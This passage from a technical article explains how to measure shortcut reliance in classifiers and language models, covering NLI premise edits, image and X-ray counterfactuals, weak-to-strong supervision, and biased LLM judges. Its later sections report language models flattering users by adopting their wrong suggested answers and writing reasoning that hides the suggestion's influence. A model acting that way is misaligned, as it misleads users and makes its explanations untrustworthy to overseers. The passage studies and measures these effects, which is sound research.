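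The weak cell is neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 right and often still answered neutral. The 95% interval extends about 14 points to either side, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap from the other cells. Perhaps wording typical of neutral hypotheses, such as a purpose clause, led the model to answer neutral even though the new premise confirmed the hypothesis. Entailment may also be harder to recognize when a hypothesis contains many details, because the premise has to support all of them.

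Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline shows only that full-input models might ignore the context. Their results support this conclusion better than the title's claim that "they don't". Accuracy on the edited SNLI examples averages 0.73, well below the 0.91 on the ordinary test set, and these are the best scores from five training runs. Some of the gap may come from the edited examples being harder, but some probably comes from the model relying on the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger write that the model overcomes the giveaways in many cases but not all.

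### Random premises

Writing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues took them from other examples. For each example that the model labels as entailment or contradiction, their test replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The new premise is unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label should be neutral. The model's attentiveness is the share of its answers that change, averaged over five random premises per example, so a model that uses only the hypothesis would score zero.

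They applied the test to ten datasets, replacing one part of the input in each. The table shows the results for six of them across up to twelve fine-tuned models. It also gives the accuracy of the best partial-input model and the score from always choosing the most common label.

| Dataset | Task | Most common label | Best partial-input model | Attentiveness of full-input models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
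| RTE | NLI | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97.0% to 100% |
| WANLI | NLI | 48.3% | 55.7% | 97.8% to 99.8% |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | NLI | 35.4% | 61.7% | 46.9% to 81.8% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | 55.8% | 58.6% | 78.7% to 100% |
| QQP | Paraphrase detection | 63.2% | 78.8% | 97.1% to 99.9% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Question answering | 33.4% | 98.5% | 97.6% to 99.5% |

On SQuAD2.0, the partial-input model received the question and an unrelated passage with the answer inserted at a random point. It found the answer almost every time, yet the full-input models nearly always changed their answers when the input changed. On MultiNLI, a partial-input model also did well, but the full-input models often kept their answers when the input changed. A partial-input model's success is therefore poor evidence of what a full-input model relies on. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance depends on the task and the dataset.

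Accuracy doesn't reliably indicate attentiveness either. The lowest attentiveness score on MultiNLI, 46.9%, came from a model that was only 60.9% accurate, but in five of the six model families the larger version was more accurate and less attentive than the smaller one. Similarly, when GPT-3 was given nine examples in its prompt instead of none, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized parts of the benchmark.

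In visual question answering, an image-and-text model called BLIP changed its answer 89.6% of the time when given a different question, but only 65.1% of the time when given a different image. These rates suggest that BLIP relied more on the question than on the image, although the paper describes the result as greater attention to images. A few of the unchanged answers were legitimate, since a yes-or-no question can have the same answer for two images.

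Elazar and colleagues summarize Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion as "no reliance", which makes the two papers' results seem more different than they are. RoBERTa-base averaged 73% accuracy on the rewritten SNLI premises and changed 73.4% of its answers on MultiNLI when given random premises. The match is partly a coincidence, since the measures and datasets differ, but in both cases the model used the premise most of the time and failed to respond correctly about a quarter of the time.

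The edits also differ in difficulty. A random premise is usually about something else, so a model only has to notice that the sentences are unrelated. Srikanth and Rudinger's premises still describe the same girl and the same ox, so a model has to understand what changed. A low score with random premises is therefore strong evidence that the model ignores the premise, but a high score is weak evidence that it reasons well. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly, because two random sentences share few words.

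They could not use the test on SNLI because neutral was the correct label for only 70% of the 50 random pairs they checked by hand. Many SNLI premises mention "a man" or "a woman", and the labels assume that both sentences refer to the same person where possible. So a sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard contradicts one about a person walking over rough ground with a big bag.

### Repainted ships and redrawn X-rays

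Shortcuts are often easier to edit in images, because an evaluator can change one region and keep the rest. *HullProbe* planted a shortcut in a task with two classes of ship, which differ in their superstructure, the part above the hull. The hull had a red or blue tint that correlated strongly with the class in the training images but not in the test images. *HullProbe* then repainted the hull in the other color and counted how many correct predictions changed.

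The next table compares an ordinary model with one debiased by DFR, which retrains only the last layer on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the class. The last row averages the results for three shortcuts. In each, a whole hull from another ship correlated with the class, and the test swaps that hull.

| Planted shortcut | Flip rate, ordinary model | Flip rate, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Hull color | 39% | 12% |
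| Background color | 43% | 14% |
| Small watermark | 8% | 2% |
| Hull from another ship | 56% | 12% |

The watermark was too small for the models to learn, so its flip rate is close to zero, as it should be. Across 35 combinations of shortcut, debiasing method and training run, the flip rate after repainting correlated with worst-group accuracy at −0.97. For hull swaps, the correlation was −0.94 across 45 combinations.

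Such high correlations are not very surprising, because repainting the hull turns a bias-aligned image into a bias-conflicting one, and a model whose answers often flip will also do badly on real bias-conflicting images. The results do confirm that the edits work as intended. Unlike worst-group accuracy, the flip rate doesn't require shortcut annotations.

*HullProbe* also tested a model trained on 26 real ship types, replacing one part of a ship at a time with a part from another type. Averaged over many combinations of parts, this flipped the prediction 18% of the time. But using the same part from another ship of the same type, which shouldn't affect the answer, also caused many flips. After subtracting these, 6% remained, so about two-thirds of the apparent reliance came from visible seams left by the edits and ordinary differences between ships of one type.

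When an edit changes the model's answer, the new answer matters as well. When a ship kept its superstructure but received another type's hull, the model still gave the original type 73% of the time, switched to the hull's type only 4.8% of the time, and chose a third type in the remaining cases. Most of the changed answers therefore suggest that the edit confused the model, not that the hull determined its answer.

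On the same real ships, *HullProbe* compared six training methods that don't require labels for the shortcut, including one that trains against a deliberately biased model. None detectably reduced the hull's share of the model's sensitivity (the smallest detectable reduction was about 0.04), and swapping backgrounds during training raised it by 0.07. It isn't clear that the share should fall, though, because some ship types have distinctive hulls.

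Cutting and pasting doesn't work when the shortcut affects the whole image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. The suspected shortcut was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The researchers trained an image generator to redraw each X-ray as if taken from the other direction.

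They then trained classifiers on ten datasets in which the direction predicted the disease more and more strongly. In the most biased dataset, 81% of the back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. The share of predictions that changed after redrawing rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. AUC, the usual performance measure, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. It stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 because the test images had the same bias as the training images. Harmless edits, such as mirroring the image or slightly shifting its color, changed about the same number of predictions at every level of bias.

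Xing and colleagues also added redrawn images to the training data to debias the classifier. At the highest level of bias, the flip rate was 59.3% without the extra images and 11.5% with them, while AUC on real images was about the same (0.70 without and 0.71 with). They warn against using the same generator for training and auditing, because a classifier could learn not to flip its predictions on that generator's edits while still relying on the shortcut as much as before. According to their appendix, they used different generators for the two, but in the main text they name the auditing generator as the source of the training images too. Even if the generators were different, both came from the same family of methods, so the audit was only partly independent.

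Scoring a debiased model with the sub-model used in training has the same problem, and so does Elazar and colleagues' attempt to improve attentiveness. They added pairs with random premises, labeled neutral, to T5-large's training data. Its attentiveness on MultiNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the model had been trained on exactly this kind of edit, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that it would handle a carefully rewritten premise better than before.

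### Counting flips before and after debiasing

The useful examples to edit when testing a debiasing result are those on which the main model and the sub-model agree, because why they agree is unknown.

1. Choose test examples that the sub-model and the main model label correctly, both before and after debiasing.
2. Write three versions of each example, with an evidence edit, a shortcut edit and a harmless edit that changes neither the evidence nor the shortcut.
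3. Ask someone who doesn't know the intended labels to label the edited examples, and drop those where the labels don't match.
4. Run the sub-model on the edited examples. If it rarely changes its answer after the shortcut edits, they have probably left the shortcut in place.
5. Run the main model from before and after debiasing on the same edited examples, count the changed answers, and record the new labels.

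In a hypothetical NLI test, an evaluator has a standard model and two debiased models, A and B, and chooses 200 examples that all three and the sub-model label correctly.

| | Standard model | Debiased model A | Debiased model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the sub-model, full test set | 72% | 67% | 67% |
| Answers changed by harmless edits | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Answers changed by shortcut edits | 60 | 30 | 68 |
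| After evidence edits: new correct label | 140 | 166 | 128 |
| After evidence edits: old label | 52 | 26 | 50 |
| After evidence edits: another wrong label | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Both debiased models agree with the sub-model five points less than the standard model does. Subtracting the harmless flips from the shortcut flips gives (60 − 10)/200 = 25% for the standard model, 10% for A and 23% for B. The evidence edits give a similar result, with A keeping the old label on half as many examples as the standard model and B on almost as many. Model A relies less on the shortcut, while model B has mostly become less stable, so more of its answers change after any edit.

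The earlier formula for paired differences also gives the standard error of a difference in flip rates. Suppose 36 shortcut edits flipped only the standard model's answer and 6 flipped only A's. A's flip rate is then 15 points lower than the standard model's, with a standard error of 3.1 points. As with agreement rates, the evaluator should repeat the test on several training runs of each model.

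Requiring correct answers from every model makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the examples where debiasing changed the original answer, so it may understate the improvement. *HullProbe* used a similar restriction. As a check, it also measured changes in the probability of the correct class on a fixed set of images, whether or not the models classified them correctly, and found essentially the same result.

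### Cost, unnatural edits and new cues

Good edits take a lot of work. If debiasing changes the outcome on a fifth of the edited examples, an evaluator needs about 620 examples for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote fewer than that for both datasets together. For *HullProbe*, a person had to mark the hull's boundary on 1,014 ships, and the full test runs the classifier 384 times per image. The method also requires rigid objects with the same parts, seen from similar angles, which rules out most animals and people.

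An automatic edit may change more than intended. After Xing and colleagues' generator changed the direction of an X-ray, a separate classifier's effusion prediction matched the patient's original status in only 72.6% of cases. Some mismatches must come from that classifier's own errors, but the generator may also have added or removed signs of disease, in which case a changed prediction could be correct. The 11% flip rate at the lowest level of bias suggests that such changes were too rare to explain the 47% flip rate at the highest.

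Edits can also introduce new cues, so Srikanth and Rudinger ran a word-counting classifier on both sentences of their edited examples. It scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on δ-SNLI, so familiar word patterns did not predict the new labels. The evaluator should run a check like this for each known shortcut, because an edit that removes one can easily strengthen another. For example, "Nobody is outside" is better changed to "Everyone is indoors" than to "The park is empty", which adds a word that also occurs in the premise about the chess players. A model that relies on word overlap might switch to entailment because of that word, and the evaluator would wrongly count the flip as evidence of reliance on "nobody".

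## Agreement with weak supervisors and suggested answers in language models

Researchers also compute agreement rates for large language models. The flawed reference in this setting may be a weaker model that supplied the training labels, an answer the user suggests in the prompt, or a superficial preference, such as one for longer text. It is rarely a deliberately restricted model.

### Students that copy a weak supervisor

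Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this problem, they had a small language model supervise a large one. They fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the accuracy it could reach, called the ceiling. They measured success by

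performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy on the test set. The value is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family. The tasks were 22 language datasets, which the researchers converted to two labels each, as well as chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer.

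Student-supervisor agreement is the rate at which a student model gives the same answer as its supervisor, which takes the place of the biased sub-model. As before, any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must come from shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above that accuracy, and concluded that students were imitating some of their supervisors' errors.

Burns and colleagues then tried to reduce the imitation by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. Agreement between student and supervisor fell significantly, mainly on test examples the supervisor got wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, though the method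 did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students.

The table shows how these measures fit together in an invented two-label task with 1,000 test examples, 700 of which the supervisor labels correctly.

| Large model trained on | Right where supervisor is right | Right where supervisor is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 665 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 78.5% | 84.5% | 40% |
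| Weak labels, with confidence loss | 651 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 86.1% | 74.1% | 76% |
| Correct labels (ceiling) | 672 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 91.2% | 73.2% | 100% |

In the second row, agreement is lower than accuracy, so the student matches the correct labels more often than the labels it was trained on. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few of their most successful cases. With two labels, agreement falls below accuracy exactly when the student is right on more than half of the examples that the supervisor gets wrong.

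The split is much more informative than the overall rate, but it doesn't prove imitation in a two-label task, where two models that are both wrong on an example always give the same answer. In the table, the ceiling model never saw the supervisor's labels but still repeats 60 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, presumably because those examples are difficult. The first student repeats 180, so about 120 is a better estimate of how many it learned from the weak labels. The ceiling model is similar to the reference model recommended earlier, and calculating the gap recovered already requires one.

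The same problem affects their finding that larger students agree less with the supervisor's errors. Larger models would probably do better on those examples whatever labels they were trained on. The way accuracy changed during training is stronger evidence of imitation. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point, which can only be found using the correct labels, recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Shared difficulty would not explain why more training on weak labels made the student worse.

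### Later work on inherited errors

These experiments used models from 2023, but newer models also learn their supervisors' mistakes. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that strong models overfit to wrong weak labels on mathematical problems. They warn that simply removing those examples can lower the quality of the remaining questions and make the strong model generalize poorly to hard ones.

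Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success with filtering. They trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was correct, then kept the labels it rated most likely to be correct. In one test on general knowledge questions, the supervisor was 43.1% accurate and the student, before training, was 73.8% accurate. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student to only 74.7%, while filtered labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. The filter needs correct labels from a related dataset and tends to keep easier examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues think the easier examples help the student learn, whereas Shi and colleagues see the loss of good questions as a danger. Measuring the student's accuracy on difficult questions would help test both views.

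The errors a student copies also depend on the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically that a linear student inherits only the parts of its supervisors' errors that it can represent. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This fits the earlier finding by Goel and colleagues that students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own, as measured by CAPA before training.

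Errors that a student model rarely makes before training can affect what it learns from a teacher. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them. Qwen3 students that already made a particular error in at least 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate of that error within 42 training steps. A student that did not already make the error did not learn it. An agreement rate measured before training would hardly distinguish these students, because a difference of 0.11% is about one answer in 900.

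The supervisor may also have learned a shortcut. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied datasets in which a minority of examples break the usual pattern, such as photos of cows away from pasture. Their theory and experiments suggest that the student's advantage over its supervisor shrinks when the share of such examples differs between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels for the student.

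### Counting answers that match a suggestion

Language models often agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer can also change a model's written reasoning, which then justifies the suggestion without mentioning its influence. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, measured the effect with the biased reasoning rate. If h is a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, then

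biased reasoning rate = P(model answers h | h suggested) − P(model answers h | nothing suggested)

The first term is an agreement rate in which the "sub-model" always gives the suggested answer. The second term is needed because a model would sometimes choose that answer even without the suggestion.

To reduce the bias, Chua and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers to ordinary questions, added a suggested answer to each question, and trained the model to still give its original answer. This method, which they call bias-augmented consistency training, requires no correct labels because the model is trained on its own answers. The table shows the results on 600 questions from datasets not used in this training. The last column is calculated from the other two.

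| Model and prompt | Correct | Suggested wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no suggestion | 61.7% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5, wrong suggestion | 48.0% | 35.5% | 16.5% |
| After consistency training, wrong suggestion | 59.0% | 15.6% | 25.4% |

Before training, the biased reasoning rate was 35.5 − 12.5 = 23.0 points. Afterward it was 15.6 − 12.5 = 3.1 points, a reduction of about 86%. Without the subtraction, the reduction would appear to be only 56%, from 35.5% to 15.6%. Correct answers rose by 11 points and other wrong answers by about nine. Both increases support the claim of success, because all three percentages moved back close to those for the prompt without a suggestion.

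The subtraction is a better correction than chance agreement because it uses the same questions, so a tempting option or a difficult question affects both terms. It is imperfect here because Chua and colleagues used the original model's 12.5% baseline for the trained model too. The trained model was slightly less accurate without suggestions, at 59.4%. If its extra errors were spread over the wrong options in the same way, its own baseline would be about 13.3%, and its biased reasoning rate would be 2.3 points instead of 3.1.

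A larger change in accuracy can reverse the conclusion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports how often a model avoids the suggested wrong answer on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, without subtracting a baseline. The next table estimates the baseline as a third of each model's error rate without suggestions, assuming that the suggestion is a random wrong option.

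| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy, no suggestion | Chose suggested wrong answer | Estimated baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.3% | 14.0% | 3.2% | 10.8 points |
| Consistency training | 89.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 7.2 points |
| Training on GPT-3.5's old answers | 66.4% | 18.6% | 11.2% | 7.4 points |

Training on old answers made Gemini look more sycophantic by the uncorrected rate, but after the correction, it seems to have reduced the effect of suggestions about as much as consistency training did. It was still a bad method because it lowered accuracy by 24 points. Irpan and colleagues also tried training models to keep their internal activations the same when a suggestion is added. On Gemma 3 27B, this raised the rate of avoiding the suggested answer from 67.8% to 80.1% and accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3%.

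### Models that avoid the suggested answer

Subtracting a baseline doesn't show whether a model has learned to distrust suggestions. Suppose that, without suggestions, a model is right 62% of the time and chooses a particular wrong option 12.5% of the time. After training, it rejects the suggested option in a quarter of cases where it would otherwise have chosen it. With wrong suggestions, its match rate drops from 12.5% to 9.4%, a biased reasoning rate of −3.1 points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for zero on a few hundred questions. With correct suggestions, its accuracy drops from 62% to 46.5%.

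This reversed bias is therefore about five times easier to see with correct suggestions, but Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong ones. Chua and colleagues guarded against the problem in training by suggesting a random option, so the suggestion was sometimes right. In Irpan and colleagues' training data, the user always prefers a wrong answer. An accurate model would rarely have chosen that answer on the original question, so a model could meet most of its training targets by learning to reject whatever the user suggests. Their results don't show that this happened, but their tests would probably miss a mild version.

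An evaluator should test correct and wrong suggestions separately, and measure how much each suggestion changes the rate at which the model gives that answer. Both changes should be near zero for a model that ignores suggestions, positive for one that follows them, and negative for one that avoids them. Whether zero is the right goal depends on the use. The user in these tests has no special knowledge, but a doctor's suggestion about a patient may be good evidence.

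Training against suggestions can also make a model ignore instructions it should follow. Chua and colleagues tested their model on tasks with unusual instructions, such as repeating a sentence with its mistakes intact. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for a control model trained on its own answers without added suggestions.

Nor does a low rate for one kind of suggestion guarantee a low rate for others. On eight biases absent from training, such as a misleading example in the prompt, the biased reasoning rate fell by 37% on average. It fell by 71% when an example in the prompt had a wrong label, but by only 11% when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer. (The appendix seems to swap the raw match rates for that bias and for irrelevant facts, because subtracting the baseline from each gives the other's published rate.)

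Unfinished reasoning can also act as a suggestion. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model continued a student's flawed solutions from different points. As the teacher received more of the student's text, its share of correct answers fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that repeated the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Among the teacher's wrong answers, the share matching the student's (the matching-error share) rose from 8% to 50%, which suggests that the teacher was following the student's mistakes and not just failing on hard problems. But a model that repeats a mistake may still be able to recognize it. When asked to find errors in the reasoning, the teacher remained about as precise, and 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged were real.

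### Judges that prefer a familiar style

Language models also serve as judges that choose the better of two texts. In this setting, the flawed reference can be a rule that does not depend on the texts' content. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such rules in *Style over Substance* for EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which a judge receives a video and two descriptions of the emotions in it, and predicts which description a person preferred. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions in the main dataset, and each pair came from two different systems.

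One of the content-blind predictors was a logistic regression that received only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the systems that wrote them. A simpler rule, which always chose the system whose descriptions had won more often in the training data, agreed with the human choice on 66% of the 1,625 pairs. The judges did not receive the systems' names, but a word-counting classifier could identify the system from its text 99.5% of the time, so the systems' identities were available to the judges from the text.

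The table gives each predictor's F1 score on all pairs and on the 552 pairs where the human choice conflicts with the win-rate rule. The score averages over the two possible choices, and random guessing scores about 50.

| Predictor | All pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate rule | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| Length and system name | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Trained text judge | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Trained text judge, more data | 66.7 | 20.7 |
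| Trained video judge, 8 frames, no audio | 67.0 | 27.4 |
| Trained video judge, 12 frames and audio | 66.8 | 27.5 |
| Trained video judge, 16 frames and audio | 67.2 | 31.2 |
| Trained video judge, with written reasoning | 59.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, no training on this task | 64.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no training on this task | 64.9 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, no training on this task | 55.7 | 44.7 |
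| Text reward model | 61.3 | 26.6 |
| Text reward model, debiased | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Video reward model | 58.2 | 32.7 |
| Video reward model, debiased | 46.2 | 58.4 |

A predictor that receives neither the video nor the descriptions does about as well as the best judges, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a judge checked the descriptions against the video. On pairs where the human choice conflicted with the rule, the trained judges agreed with the rule 63% to 80% of the time.

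Debiasing did not reveal a better judge. Yang and colleagues trained reward models, which score each description, to separate the part of the score related to length and system from the rest, then used only the rest. The text version was close to guessing on both sets. The video version scored higher on the conflicting pairs but below 50% overall, because its bias was reversed and it agreed with the rule on only 42.4% of those pairs.

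However, low scores on the conflicting pairs are weaker evidence than they appear, because some systems may really write better descriptions and only one person labeled each pair in this dataset. Suppose the better-performing system's description is truly better in 90% of pairs, but 30% of the human labels are wrong. The rule would agree with the labels 66% of the time, as it does here. A perfect judge would score only 70% on all pairs and about 21% on the conflicting ones, where most of the labels would be wrong. That is close to the trained text judge's result. Such a high error rate may be unrealistic, and a judge without the video can't be perfect, but the example shows why an evaluator should have several people label the conflicting pairs before attributing low scores to the judge.

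Length mattered less than which system wrote the description. A predictor that used only length scored 56.1 on all pairs, and one that used only the system names scored 65.5. But in an older and smaller EmoPrefer dataset, where two systems wrote all the descriptions, length alone scored 79.7. Whether length is a useful shortcut therefore depends heavily on which texts an evaluator pairs. On 310 pairs of similar length from the main dataset, the text judge scored 65.6 and the video judge with 12 frames and audio scored 65.3, so controlling for length revealed no benefit from the video.

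For ordinary multiple-choice questions, an options-only model is the equivalent of a content-blind predictor. It receives the answer options without the question, and might learn that the longest option is usually correct, or that three options are variations on the fourth. If it scores 45% on four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, where guessing would score 25%, the options alone reveal a good deal about the answer. But as with hypothesis-only models, this doesn't show that a model given the full question uses those clues. An evidence edit would test that by rewriting the question so that a different option is correct. An options-only language model may also infer the missing question from the options or remember it from training, so its score can reflect more than superficial patterns.

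### Differences from the classifier setting

Agreement is calculated the same way for language models, and interpreting it still requires correct answers. Li and Cai give an example in which a supervisor and its student each make the same predictions in two situations, but the true answers differ. In the first situation, the student's squared error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25. In the second, the student's is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25. Any measure of agreement between the two models would be the same in both situations, even though the student is worse than its supervisor in the first and better in the second. This is a serious limitation for weak supervision, which is meant for tasks where people can't supply the correct answers.

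The biggest difference from NLI is that no restricted model isolates the shortcut. In NLI, researchers train such a model on the same data as the main model. They can't do this for a large language model because they usually don't know everything it learned from. A weak supervisor is no substitute, because it sees the whole input and its answers mix real knowledge, shortcuts and mistakes from lack of ability. If a student agrees with the supervisor less, the evaluator can't tell which of these the student has stopped copying. Burns and colleagues describe their setting as a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias is unknown.

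An unknown bias can also go undetected. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of getting correct answers from models without reliable human labels. Prominent features unrelated to the truth misled all the prompting and probing methods it studied. The paper says such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where correct labels are unavailable.

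Suggested answers are an exception, and in one respect they provide better evidence than most classifier experiments. The evaluator writes the suggestion and so knows what the reference answer is based on. Adding the suggestion is also a shortcut edit, so the difference in match rates with and without it measures its effect.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt when they sample their text at random, and a change of format can also change the answer. In one of Chua and colleagues' tests, the model answers directly, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model then reasons step by step. They count every switch away from a correct answer as bias, assuming that an unbiased model would never switch. Some answers might have changed without the question because the model reasoned before answering the second time. Asking for the same step-by-step reasoning without "Are you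 sure?" would measure how many answers change anyway.
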